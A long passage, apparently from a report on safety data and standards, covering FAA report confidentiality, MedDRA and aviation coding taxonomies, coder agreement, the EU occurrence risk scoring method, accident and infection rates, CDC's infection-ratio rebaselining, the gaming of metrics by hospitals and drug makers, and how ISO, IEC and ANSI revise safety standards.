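Bureaucracy Times also objects that under the 2026 order, researchers, the public and people suing after an accident can no longer verify the information themselves. Three members of the public made similar arguments against the controllers' order in 2014. One said people need very detailed information to hold the FAA accountable, and another pointed to ASRS as evidence that reports could be published without names.

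The FAA replied that removing a controller's name would do little to hide who she was, because anyone who knew the airport, aircraft and time could look up who was on duty. It added that controllers could send copies of their reports to ASRS, which publishes about 10% of them after removing further details. The agency also argued that the public gains more from systematic work on risks than from occasional attention to dramatic incidents.

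The reply about names is convincing, but the argument about accountability is weaker because the FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control. When it withholds controllers' reports, it also withholds evidence about its own performance. An independent body with full access, such as an inspector general, could check that the agency acts on the reports, and could do so without exposing the people who wrote them.

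Protected reports seem to bring some safety benefits. Denmark began a campaign against runway incursions in late 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The initial rise may reflect greater awareness, so 23 is probably a fairer starting point than 52. Total reporting stayed fairly steady, which makes it less likely that pilots stopped reporting. In the United States, the FAA says controllers' reports contributed to more than 200 safety improvements in about five years, but it doesn't estimate how many accidents these prevented.

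More reports improve safety only if someone acts on them. By May 2014, reports from controllers and the technicians who maintain their equipment had led to more than 160 formal requests for correction, and slightly more than half were not yet fully resolved. After the Potomac collision, Bedford told a Senate subcommittee that the problem had been a failure to act on data, not a lack of it (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). Greater secrecy would not have corrected that failure, and might have made it harder for outsiders to press for action.

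Denmark kept individual reports secret but published an anonymised annual summary, which from 2004 included the regulator's analysis and its responses. The FAA could similarly publish how many issues in the issue registry are open, how long each has been open, and how many have no agreed action. These figures would not identify the company that submitted an issue, and the order already allows the FAA to release combined information.

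## Common definitions, codes and safety rates

Analysts can count events in a pool of reports only if the people who send them describe the same kind of event in the same way. If one doctor writes "heart attack", another "myocardial infarction" and a third "MI", an analyst who searches for the first phrase finds only one of the three reports. A taxonomy, an agreed set of categories and codes, gives all three the same code. It also limits what analysts can find later, because sharing a code makes two problems look like one, and spreading a problem's reports over six codes may hide it.

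### MedDRA, the dictionary of side effects

Drug regulators and manufacturers in most large markets code side effects with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which has five levels. A coder who reads "feeling queasy" in a report picks the matching entry at the lowest level, which contains thousands of synonyms and alternative spellings. That entry belongs to the preferred term "nausea" at the second level, where analysts often count events. Preferred terms are sorted into two levels of broader groups and then into 27 organ classes, and nausea falls under gastrointestinal disorders. A preferred term can belong to several organ classes, but only one is its primary class, so a standard summary counts each event once.

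In *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025) describe how the organisation they work for maintains the MedDRA dictionary. The International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and the drug industry agree on technical requirements, owns MedDRA. One of its committees oversees the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which edits and distributes the dictionary. Companies that need the dictionary to sell their products fund its upkeep through subscriptions that rise with their turnover, while regulators, academics and health-care providers use it free of charge.

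To add a term, users must submit a change request online. The MSSO's medical officers, including an international panel, check that the proposal is medically accurate and fits the dictionary's rules. The MSSO publishes a new English version every 1 March and 1 September, and the translations two weeks later. For the September 2022 version, it processed 1,083 requests, approving 871, rejecting 210 and suspending two, according to MedDRA MSSO (2022).

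MedDRA's twice-yearly updates were too slow in early 2020. The version released on 1 March had no terms for COVID-19, so the MSSO published an extra release in April with 68 COVID-19 terms. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which maintains a similar set of terms for device problems, normally updates it only once a year. The IMDRF says it accepts proposals from national authorities and stakeholder organisations but not from individuals.

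Each MedDRA update can change how older records are classified. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, describe a test in which Toneatti and colleagues moved 436 terms from version 5.0 to 6.1. The preferred term, the organ class or both changed for 38 of them (9%). When counts from before and after such a move are compared, a side effect may seem to have become rarer only because some of its reports are now filed under another heading. Organisations that exchange reports also need to agree on the day they will switch versions, as the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) advises.

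More detailed terms can make a safety problem harder to spot. One researcher found that 315 terms from an older World Health Organization dictionary corresponded to 943 preferred terms in MedDRA. Coders could record insomnia alone under 11 preferred terms. If a new drug has 22 reports of insomnia and coders spread them evenly over those 11 terms, each term has two reports and none stands out. To address this, the MSSO provides ready-made searches that each gather the terms related to one condition. Analysts can run some of these searches in a narrow form, which returns fewer irrelevant reports, or a broad form, which misses fewer real cases. Schroll and colleagues found that people who analyse trials rarely use techniques for grouping terms.

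### Aviation's occurrence categories

Aviation's common categories are much coarser. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team and ICAO set up a joint taxonomy team in 1999 because organisations that used different terms couldn't easily combine their data, and existing taxonomies often had no place for hazards from new technology (*CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*). Each organisation supplies one of the team's two co-chairs.

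Each category has a name, a short code such as BIRD, a definition, and notes on how to use it. One event can have several categories, as IO-Aero's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* explains, so an analyst can find an engine failure that led to a crash landing by searching for either. The notes settle borderline cases. For example, if a faulty part directly caused a drone to lose its datalink and the drone strayed from its path, coders should use only the component-failure category, according to a note in CICTT's change log.

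The coding also needs checking, so an ICAO group reviews how countries classified the previous year's accidents to aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. Its members come from about 17 state bodies, eight international organisations and eight manufacturers, according to ICAO. Data from specialised databases may still need converting to the common categories. The group that monitors airspace safety in the Asia-Pacific region, for example, has its own categories for aircraft that stray from their assigned height or track, and officials had to map these onto the common ones before they could study collision risk.

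The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) deliberately keeps its version of the taxonomy simple. Its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* includes a category only if people commonly report such events or if they are rare but important. The bureau believes that a simple scheme greatly improves data quality, and studies of coders give some support to this.

### How often coders agree

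Schroll and colleagues found only one study that compared coders of adverse events in clinical trials. In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events and chose different preferred terms for 32 of them (12%). Higher in MedDRA's hierarchy, they disagreed on only about 5%, so many of their differences were between closely related terms. In a larger sample of 1,640 events, a medical committee judged about 10% of the codes inaccurate.

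Simple percentage agreement can overstate coders' consistency, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 injuries was avoidable, and each answers "no" 80 times. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

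Agreement between coders depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking*, two researchers classified 20 hospital investigations together and then 40 separately. Their kappa was 0.95 for the main type of incident and 0.82 for the more detailed question of what went wrong. *Getting the whole story* used a related statistic and found lower agreement on patients' complaints, with 0.69 for the broad area and 0.55 for the specific problem. Judgements about blame or prevention are harder still. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 drug reactions had been avoidable. Pairs of reviewers gave the same answer in 52 to 90% of cases, but the overall kappa was 0.31.

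Researchers disagree about how reliably people can apply the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the best-known scheme for coding human causes of accidents. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, air traffic controllers and human factors specialists both reached low agreement when they coded incidents from military air traffic control. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals from several industries and concluded that the system is reliable. They also found that training affects reliability, which may explain part of the difference. A small organisation that trains its coders briefly should probably expect results closer to the low agreement in the first study. Analysts can compare two organisations' counts of bird strikes with reasonable confidence, but not their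 counts of "inadequate supervision" unless someone has checked that both use the term the same way.

### Europe's risk score for a single occurrence

European aviation authorities must also judge how dangerous each reported occurrence could have been. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the method they have had to use since January 2021. The method ignores the actual outcome, so an occurrence in which two airliners pass 50 metres apart gets almost the highest possible score even though nobody was harmed.

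The first input is severity. An analyst decides which of ten kinds of accident, such as an airborne collision or a fire, the occurrence was most likely to become. She then estimates how many people that accident could have killed, mainly from the size of the aircraft. These two judgements determine a severity letter. The highest, X, generally means more than 100 possible deaths, but an occurrence involving a light aircraft can also be rated X if the aircraft might have crashed into a heavily populated area.

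The second input is probability, which depends on the barriers that still stood between the occurrence and the accident. The regulation lists eight in order and gives each a weight:

- design and maintenance of aircraft and infrastructure (5)
- planning before the flight (2)
- rules and procedures (3)
- people noticing the danger and acting (2)
- warning systems (3)
- late recovery (1)
- protections, which include luck (1)
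- low energy, which applies only to a few kinds of accident, such as damage on the ground (1)

The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the occurrence from becoming an accident. She adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that she knows or assumes would have worked. She doesn't count earlier barriers. A table converts the sum into a score from 0 to 9, where 0 means that the accident happened.

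The output is a letter and a digit, with a colour for urgency and a number that analysts can add up. For two large airliners on a collision course, assuming that all later barriers would have worked, the results are:

| What prevented the collision | Sum of weights | Score | Risk | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed in time | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | Elevated | 100 |
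| A cockpit warning told the crews to climb or descend | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | Elevated | 1,000 |
| The pilots saw each other at the last moment | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | High | 100,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | X0 | High | 1,000,000 |

The score can depend on a guess. In the second case, the analyst may not know whether the pilots could have seen each other if the warning had failed. If she assumes they couldn't, the sum falls from 5 to 4 and the score becomes X2. The colour changes from yellow to red, and the numerical value rises tenfold to 10,000.

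These guesses matter when authorities add up a year's values to compare dangers such as airborne and runway collisions. One occurrence rated X1 counts as much as 100 rated X3, so a few judgements can decide which danger appears larger. Authorities could recalculate the totals under the opposite assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. Under the scheme, all authorities still answer the same questions in the same order, which makes their disagreements easier to find.

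### Dividing events by exposure

A rate is the number of events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which they could have happened. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to CAPA's *ICAO*, an aviation news brief. Dividing 51 by 38.7 gives a rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights.

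Other numerators give different rates for the same year. Eight of the accidents were fatal, or 0.21 per million flights. They killed 394 people on board, or about ten per million flights. IATA also calculates a "fatality risk", in which an accident counts as 1 if it kills everyone on board and as 0.1 if it kills a tenth of them. The fatality risk for 2025 was 0.17 per million flights, so on this measure the eight fatal accidents were equivalent to about 6.6 accidents without survivors.

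With numbers this small, either five or eleven fatal accidents in a year would be unsurprising even if the underlying risk stayed the same. The rate for all accidents is steadier, but it includes many in which nobody was hurt.

Changing the denominator can even reverse a comparison. In an invented example, one airline has two accidents in a million one-hour flights, and another has one accident in 200,000 ten-hour flights:

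| | Short-haul airline | Long-haul airline |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million flights | 2 | 5 |
| Accidents per million flight hours | 2 | 0.5 |

The long-haul airline looks two and a half times as dangerous when accidents are counted per flight, but four times as safe when they are counted per hour. Flights are usually the better denominator, since most airline accidents happen around take-off and landing, and every flight has one of each. Hours would suit a hazard that is present throughout the flight, such as a cabin fire. Road safety analysts generally divide by distance, including when they compare automated cars with human drivers. Some rates can't be calculated yet because nobody has settled what to count. For example, there is no standard measure of proximity for close encounters between aircraft.

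A hospital safety programme can change the denominator of an infection rate. Hospitals usually divide the number of infections from catheters in large veins by "device days", counting one for each day that each patient has a catheter. Suppose a hospital has ten infections in 5,000 device days, or 2 per 1,000. Its staff start removing catheters as soon as patients can do without them, and the next year there are six infections in 2,000 device days. The rate has risen to 3 per 1,000, although there were four fewer infections. The rate now covers only patients who still need catheters, and they are probably sicker.

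### The standardized infection ratio

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accounts for differences between hospitals with the standardized infection ratio, the number of infections a hospital observed divided by the number a statistical model predicts for it. CDC builds the model from national data for one baseline year. The model estimates how many infections the hospital would have had at that year's national rates, given its device days, patient days or operations and other risk factors. Affiliation with a medical school is one such factor, because teaching hospitals often treat more complicated cases. CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the 2022 HAI Rebaseline Project* (2023) describes the method. CDC also calculates a matching ratio for device days, which would show that the hospital in the last example had cut its use of catheters.

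If a hospital observes 12 infections and the model predicts 10, the ratio is 1.2. If CDC then adopts a newer baseline year, in which infections were rarer nationally, and the model predicts 8, the same 12 infections give a ratio of 1.5. Neither ratio would prove that the hospital is worse than average. Allowing for chance, a count of 12 is compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21, so the first ratio could reflect a true value between 0.6 and 2.1. CDC doesn't calculate a ratio when the model predicts less than one infection.

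CDC is moving from a 2015 baseline to a 2022 baseline. It had planned to change earlier, but the pandemic occupied its staff and raised infection rates in 2020 and 2021. In the CDC webinar *How Will My SIRs Change*, Sapiano and Donnelly (2024) show why the old baseline had become easy to meet. Measured against 2015, the ratio for *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, fell from 0.92 in 2016 to 0.48 in 2022, so a hospital could have almost twice the average 2022 rate and still score below 1.

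Sapiano and Donnelly calculated 2022 ratios for acute care hospitals on both baselines. Ratios were generally higher on the new baseline for *C. difficile*, urinary infections from catheters and bloodstream infections from central lines. They stayed about the same overall for a drug-resistant bloodstream infection and two kinds of surgical infection. A single hospital's ratio can still rise or fall because the new models also weigh risk factors differently. For example, a fictitious hospital has 13 infections after 133 colon operations. The old model predicts 5.4 infections and the new one predicts 6.9, so the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.9.

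The ranking of the hospitals changed little, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. This is reassuring for the metric as a whole, but a hospital close to a cut-off for a financial penalty could still cross it.

CDC keeps both baselines in use so that trends stay readable. Hospitals can still calculate ratios for any year since 2015 on the old baseline, and for 2022 onwards on the new one. To compare 2021 with 2022, a hospital has to use the old baseline for both years. To compare 2022 with 2023, it can use either baseline, as long as it uses the same one for both years. CDC's *NHSN 2022 HAI Rebaseline Fact Sheet* (2024) also tells users not to put ratios from different baselines in the same graph. When the FAA adopted a new definition of a runway incursion, it re-estimated earlier years instead. CDC's approach avoids re-estimation, but it works only while someone maintains the old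 models. Those models also become less meaningful as definitions and laboratory tests change. Part of the fall in ratios since 2015 could come from different testing rather than fewer infections.

Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, is switching to the new baseline later than CDC. Its penalty programme for hospital-acquired conditions will use the new baseline from fiscal year 2028 and its value-based purchasing programme from 2029, according to CMS's *Hospital Quality Program Updates in the FY 2026 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025). Because the penalty programme uses two years of data at a time, infections from 2025 will be measured against the old baseline in one year's penalties and against the new one in the next. Hospitals' own reports will show results under both baselines at least through the 2026 data, according to the Inpatient VIQR Support Contractor's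 *2022 Baseline Healthcare-Associated Infection Measure Results Now Available in Performance Report* (2026).

### Endorsing and retiring quality measures

Every American quality measure has its own steward, but an outside body decides whether to endorse it. A 2008 law requires the federal health department to hire a "consensus-based entity" for this work. The National Quality Forum held the role until 2023, when Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, replaced it.

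Battelle has five committees, each for one area, such as prevention or the management of acute illness. They assess whether a measure is important, reliable and valid, how easily hospitals can collect the data, and whether people can use the results. Equity is an optional criterion, according to CMS. Members serve for three years and review measures each spring and autumn. They spend the first two years in an advisory group and the third in the smaller group that decides on endorsement. Before that group meets, each member writes an independent review, drawing on public comments, the developer's replies and an assessment by Battelle's staff (Battelle sets out these duties for applicants).

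The law also requires a process for updating endorsed measures and retiring obsolete ones. Under the National Quality Forum, committees reviewed each measure about every three years, alongside new measures on the same subject, and stewards sent in updates annually. The reviews are now five years apart. This saves work for stewards and committees, but a measure that has fallen behind medical practice can keep its endorsement longer.

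A measure can stay in use after it loses endorsement. CMS prefers endorsed measures for its public reports and payment programmes but can adopt others, and it decides separately when to drop a measure.

CMS can drop a measure when it is "topped out", meaning that nearly every hospital scores well on it. CMS applies two tests: whether scores at the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable, and whether the spread of scores is very small after leaving out the extremes. If the 75th percentile is 99.2% and the 90th is 99.6%, the measure can't be used to distinguish good hospitals from very good ones, and a few missing records could determine which hospitals earn a bonus. In 2012, CMS stopped collecting data on whether heart attack patients received aspirin on arrival, because almost all of them did.

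Performance may slip once an indicator is retired and nobody measures it. In 2014, the NHS in England stopped paying family doctors for meeting 12 quality indicators. Minchin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018 that recorded performance on those indicators fell immediately. It fell much less for laboratory tests, whose results reach the patient's record automatically, than for advice that a doctor has to write down. Much of the decline was therefore probably in record-keeping, although performance on the tests fell too. A steward could guard against such declines by measuring a retired indicator in a small sample every few years, which would cost far less than collecting it from everyone.

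Another option is to replace a measure of what staff do with a measure of what happens to patients. From fiscal year 2030, CMS will drop two measures of whether hospital patients receive treatment to prevent blood clots and add one that counts clots after surgery (*FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital*, 2026). CMS did not explain the choice in its summary, so the old measures may or may not have been topped out. The new measure is closer to what patients care about, but clots also depend on how ill the patients were, so it needs risk adjustment like CDC's for infections.

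### When people game the numbers

Critics often object that once rewards depend on a safety metric, people will improve the metric instead of safety. The sums at stake can be large. Hospitals in the worst-performing quarter of Medicare's programme on hospital-acquired conditions lose 1% of their Medicare fee-for-service payments. Medicare's value-based purchasing programme withholds 2% of each hospital's base payments and redistributes the money according to performance.

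The choice of code alone can hide harm. Schroll and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The original report said that patients "generally" tolerated the drug well, but more patients on it than on the placebo had "emotional lability". The FDA and independent experts examined the cases and found that the coders had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies, and had coded others with these tendencies under aggression or worsening depression. Schroll and colleagues say the miscoding was apparently deliberate. The company had an obvious interest in making the drug look safe, and readers of the published tables could not have noticed the miscoding.

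The FDA responded by taking the coding away from the companies. It had experts at Columbia University reclassify the events from trials of antidepressants in young people, without knowing which patients had taken the drug. Across 24 trials combined, about 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. In 2004 the FDA ordered antidepressant labels to carry its most prominent type of warning. Blind recoding worked here, but it takes expert time and requires the original descriptions of the events, so a regulator can't do it for every side effect.

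An easier remedy is a common manual that leaves coders less freedom. MedDRA has one. Under its 2012 advice on self-harm, if a report said that a patient had "cut her own wrist", the coder was to record a self-inflicted laceration, and a suicide attempt only if the report clearly gave that purpose. This kept coders from guessing the patient's intent, but it scattered probable suicide attempts among other injuries, so analysts had to search for the whole group of related terms to find them.

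Hospitals report their own infections, so they have similar opportunities. In 2015, CDC and CMS jointly warned against three practices they had heard some hospitals were using: testing patients without symptoms on arrival so that later infections would count as pre-existing, avoiding tests that might reveal an infection, and letting senior staff overrule CDC's definitions. The agencies didn't say how common these practices were. CMS also audits medical records from a sample of hospitals, which can reveal an infection that staff found but didn't report.

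For some infections, including *C. difficile*, CDC counts positive laboratory results instead of relying on a doctor's diagnosis. This leaves hospitals little room to lower their counts by classifying cases differently. But if nobody tests for an infection, there is no result to count, and the patient's chart may contain no evidence of it. To detect missed infections, an auditor would need to know how many tests each hospital ordered and for which patients.

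## How standards bodies revise safety standards

MedDRA's codes and CDC's definitions make reports of past events comparable. Safety standards do the same for hazard analyses, including those of events that have never happened. Most safety standards are consensus standards, which are technical documents that a committee of interested parties agrees on under a standards body's rules.

Suppose an aircraft maker buys brakes from one company and the computer that controls them from another. Under ARP4761, the aviation industry's usual method of safety assessment, both suppliers list their equipment's functions, identify how each could fail, and place the effect in one of five severity classes. They then use fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis to find what could cause each failure. The aircraft maker can combine the two fault trees because "loss of braking" and "catastrophic" mean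 the same thing in both. If each supplier used its own method, someone would have to redo at least one of the analyses.

A safety standard usually sets the vocabulary and method but leaves decisions about risk to its users. ISO 14971, on medical devices, defines terms such as hazard, harm and risk and sets out the steps of risk management, but each manufacturer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two makers of infusion pumps can follow the standard, find the same hazard and make different decisions about it, though a reviewer can see where they differ. The hazard logs that English hospitals keep for their software are similar.

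### The life of an ISO standard

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one per country. ISO expects its committees to need few procedures of their own, so a committee on pacemakers follows much the same steps as one on screws.

A project starts with a proposal that the committee's members vote on. A proposal for a new standard needs two-thirds of the votes, and four or five countries must promise to take part. A working group of volunteer experts from the national bodies then writes the text, as FORCE Technology's *The life cycle of standards* describes.

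National bodies usually have at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, and the committee can circulate further drafts until it reaches consensus. Consensus means that no important interest still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text, even if not everyone agrees with it.

The next draft goes to all ISO members for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose the participating countries vote 17 to 7 in favour and ten other countries vote 7 to 3 in favour. The draft has 71% support among participating countries, but it fails because 10 of the 34 total votes (29%) are against.

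If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, members vote again on a final draft, which they can only accept or reject. ISO then publishes the standard. Its schedules for the whole process range from 18 months to three years.

Within five years of publication, ISO asks its members whether they use the standard and whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Confirmation leaves the text unchanged and starts another five-year period, so a standard can pass every review on time and still become badly outdated. The European standards body CEN does not separately review the ISO standards it has adopted, according to its *Review of European Standards*. It treats the European version as confirmed if ISO confirms the original, and proposes withdrawing it if ISO withdraws the original.

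### Stability dates and continuous maintenance

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, follows similar steps but gives each publication a stability date, the year until which the committee intends to leave the text unchanged. The committee must then decide whether to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw the publication.

The time between a standard's publication and its stability date depends on the subject. In a list from IEC (2024), one standard published in 2018 has a stability date of 2026, and another published in May 2024 has a date of 2027. The draft software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) proposes 2028, probably only a year or so after publication. Users can plan around such a date, but it only commits the committee to deciding whether to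 change the standard.

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards and approves their documents as American National Standards. These organisations can review a standard every five years or put it under continuous maintenance. Under continuous maintenance, anyone can propose a change to any part of the standard at any time, and the committee must deal with the proposal on a published schedule. If four years pass without a revision, the organisation must reaffirm or withdraw the standard.

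If an engineer finds a missing hazard a year after a standard is published, an ISO or IEC committee can start an early revision, but it doesn't have to act before the next review. A committee that uses continuous maintenance has to answer her. Continuous maintenance gives users a faster way to correct a standard, but they also have to check more often that they have the current text.

### Four revision histories

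Four widely used safety standards have aged at very different speeds:

| Standard | Subject | Editions | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4761 | Safety assessment of civil aircraft | 1996, 2023 | 27 years |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for medical devices | 2000, 2007, 2019 | 12 years |
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions that depend on electronics and software | 1998–2000, 2010, third edition due in 2027 | About 17 years |
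| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products | 2020, 2022, 2023 | 2 years |

SAE International, an engineering society, published ARP4761, its guidelines for assessing aircraft safety, when aircraft systems were more separate than they are now. In a modern airliner, one computer may serve several functions, so a single fault can affect systems that analysts could once have assessed separately. The 2023 revision added a method for tracing how a failure spreads between systems, guidance on generating safety analyses from computer models of a design, and a fuller assessment of the whole aircraft.

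Users needed help with the revised standards. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, publishes its own version of ARP4761 as ED-135. In 2025, its working group on complex aircraft systems finished an internal report on what had changed, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The group is also preparing a report on how to use STPA, a technique for finding unsafe interactions even when no part has failed. SAE International's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains unclear parts of a companion standard on aircraft development, which SAE revised at the same time as ARP4761. Notices like this let a committee respond to users' questions without revising the standard again.

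ISO 14971 changed mainly in response to how manufacturers and regulators used it. Manufacturers already had to collect information after production, and the 2007 edition required them to collect it during production too. The 2019 edition gave more detail on learning from devices in use, made clear that the risk management process covers data security, and defined "benefit" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, if nurses regularly press the wrong button on a pump, the manufacturer should take that misuse into account even though the instructions forbid it. The basic steps stayed the same, so manufacturers could update their existing risk files without starting again.

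IEC 61508 is the general standard for equipment such as an electronic controller that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. Committees for particular industries have adapted it, and some have covered new developments before IEC 61508 did. The consultancy Gofore (2025) says the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the car industry's version, already covers many of the developments that prompted the revision of IEC 61508.

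The third edition of IEC 61508 has been in draft since at least October 2022, when Ladkin (2022) told other safety engineers in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that the draft contained material that would make some people very unhappy. IEC put a later draft to a 12-week vote that ended in May 2025. The part on hardware reached the final-draft stage a year later, and voting on the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

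The main changes to the general requirements include more detailed rules on people's competence and on how independent of a project its safety assessors must be (IEC, 2026). Another part revises the advice on "proven in use" arguments, in which a company relies on a component's past record instead of evidence about how it was developed.

UL 4600 is the youngest of the four and has changed fastest. UL, an American safety organisation, wrote it for products such as self-driving cars. A company has to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its product is acceptably safe, and the standard lists many hazards and mistakes that the argument should address. The 2022 edition mostly clarified the first, and the 2023 edition added material on autonomous lorries. The standard has probably changed quickly partly because anyone can propose a change at any time, and because a missing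 item is easier to add to a list than to a method whose steps depend on one another.

### How laws keep old versions in use

Whether a new edition of a standard takes legal effect depends on how the regulation refers to it. A dated reference covers only the edition it names, while an undated reference covers whichever edition is current. When US federal agencies incorporate a standard into a regulation, the reference covers only the named edition. This prevents a private committee from changing the law without any public process.

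Regulations can go on citing a specific edition of a standard for decades. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, still requires overhead cranes installed since August 1971 to meet the design specifications in a 1967 standard. OSHA generally doesn't penalise employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. This reduces the harm the rule does, but employers have to know about the policy to benefit from it.

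Aviation regulators can put safety goals in regulations and recognise standards separately, which lets them accept a revised standard without writing a new regulation. The FAA does this for small aeroplanes. In November 2026, it issued a notice accepting a 2025 specification from the standards body ASTM as a way to comply with 65 sections of its rules, according to AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*. It declined to give general acceptance to certain provisions on preventing loss of control, and added its own test methods for lithium batteries. Manufacturers can propose other ways to comply.

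The FDA keeps a list of recognised standards for medical devices. A manufacturer that declares conformity with one of them can usually submit less evidence on the requirements it covers. The FDA recognised the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 almost immediately but accepted declarations of conformity with the 2007 edition until 25 December 2022, which gave companies three years to update their procedures.

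In the European Union, a device that conforms to a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements only once the European Commission has cited that edition of the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission did not cite the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, under the new Medical Device Regulation until May 2022. That was almost two and a half years after ISO published it, so faster committee work would not have removed the delay. Companies could use the new edition in the meantime, but without the presumption of conformity.

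### Speed against stability

Engineers who follow an old standard can miss hazards that its committee never considered. They may also fill the gaps with their own methods, and then their analyses are no longer comparable. The industries that moved ahead of IEC 61508 did so through their own standards, but a company working alone may not tell anyone what it changed.

One reason to revise safety standards infrequently is that engineering projects take years. Suppose an aircraft takes eight years to develop and the safety standard changes every two. The manufacturer would see four new editions before delivering the first aircraft, and each could require new training, new software and repeated analysis. Regulators can set which edition applies at the start of a project, but manufacturers might then have used different methods for two aircraft that enter service in the same year.

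A standards committee learns whether an analysis missed important hazards only after products have been in use for a while. If it revises the analysis method every year or two, it will mostly be responding to readers' comments rather than to experience with the products. Such comments are useful for correcting unclear wording, but they are a poor reason to replace a method that works.

Committees can keep the core method stable and put the parts that date quickly in separate documents. In 2019, the ISO 14971 committee moved most of its guidance into a separate report, which it can update without changing the requirements. The IEC did something similar in 2025, when it published advice on object-oriented programming, a common way of organising software, ahead of the new edition of IEC 61508. This looks like the best compromise, but companies can ignore guidance more easily than requirements,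 and a regulator that recognises a standard may not recognise its guidance.

### Who does the work and who pays

Volunteer experts write most of a standard's text, usually on their employers' time. EUROCAE has 12 staff and about 5,000 experts, who held 257 working group meetings in 2025. In the United States, the professional automation society ISA published the first part of a standard on industrial control systems, produced by a committee of more than 350 volunteers (ISA, 2026).

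Companies that can spare engineers for years of meetings have the most influence over safety standards. For example, engineers from Airbus and Thales chair EUROCAE's working group on AI. They know the technology well, but their employers will also have to follow the resulting standard. ANSI's criteria for balance limit any single interest to one-third of the members of a committee that writes a safety standard. Regulators can also take part directly, as EASA does through seats on EUROCAE's governing council and its technical committee.

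In 2025, EUROCAE got 48% of its operating income from membership fees, 28% from a European Commission grant, 11% from training and 8% from document sales. Many other standards bodies depend more on sales, and their prices can be high for a small company or an independent researcher. One reseller charges $2,652.99 for a complete set of the process industry's functional safety standard, which it lists as IEC (2026). Some bodies also charge for drafts. IEC (2025) offered the final draft of a four-page amendment on machinery safety for 825 Swiss francs during a six-week vote, and the price included the full amended standard once it was final. DIN (2025), the German member of ISO, charged at least €74.04 for the draft of IEC 61508's general requirements that it had opened for public comment.

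Opponents of these prices have had some success in court. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal documents online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, which European bodies had written at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. Three of them covered toys. The Commission refused, partly because of copyright. On 5 March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-588/21 P that the Commission had to disclose them. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law.

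The ruling applies only to harmonised standards and the public's right to see documents that EU institutions hold. The court did not decide whether copyright protects those standards. ISO and the IEC later brought a case against the Commission over access to European standards that contain their texts. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that had become part of the law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

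Standards bodies argue that free access would remove the money that funds their committees. Companies would still have reasons to pay for membership, such as influence over the text, but some may join partly to get the documents. EUROCAE could therefore lose more than the 8% of its income that comes from sales, and a body that relies mainly on sales might need public funding. UL lets anyone read UL 4600 online for free but charges for copies to download or print. Online access would be enough for a researcher checking a company's claims, but less convenient for an engineer who uses the text every day.

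### AI in safety-related systems at the end of 2026

Conventional safety standards assume that people write software from requirements and can trace each piece of code back to one of them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can read the resulting numerical settings as a design. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, concludes that developers need different safety arguments for these models, and that engineers have not yet agreed what good practice is.

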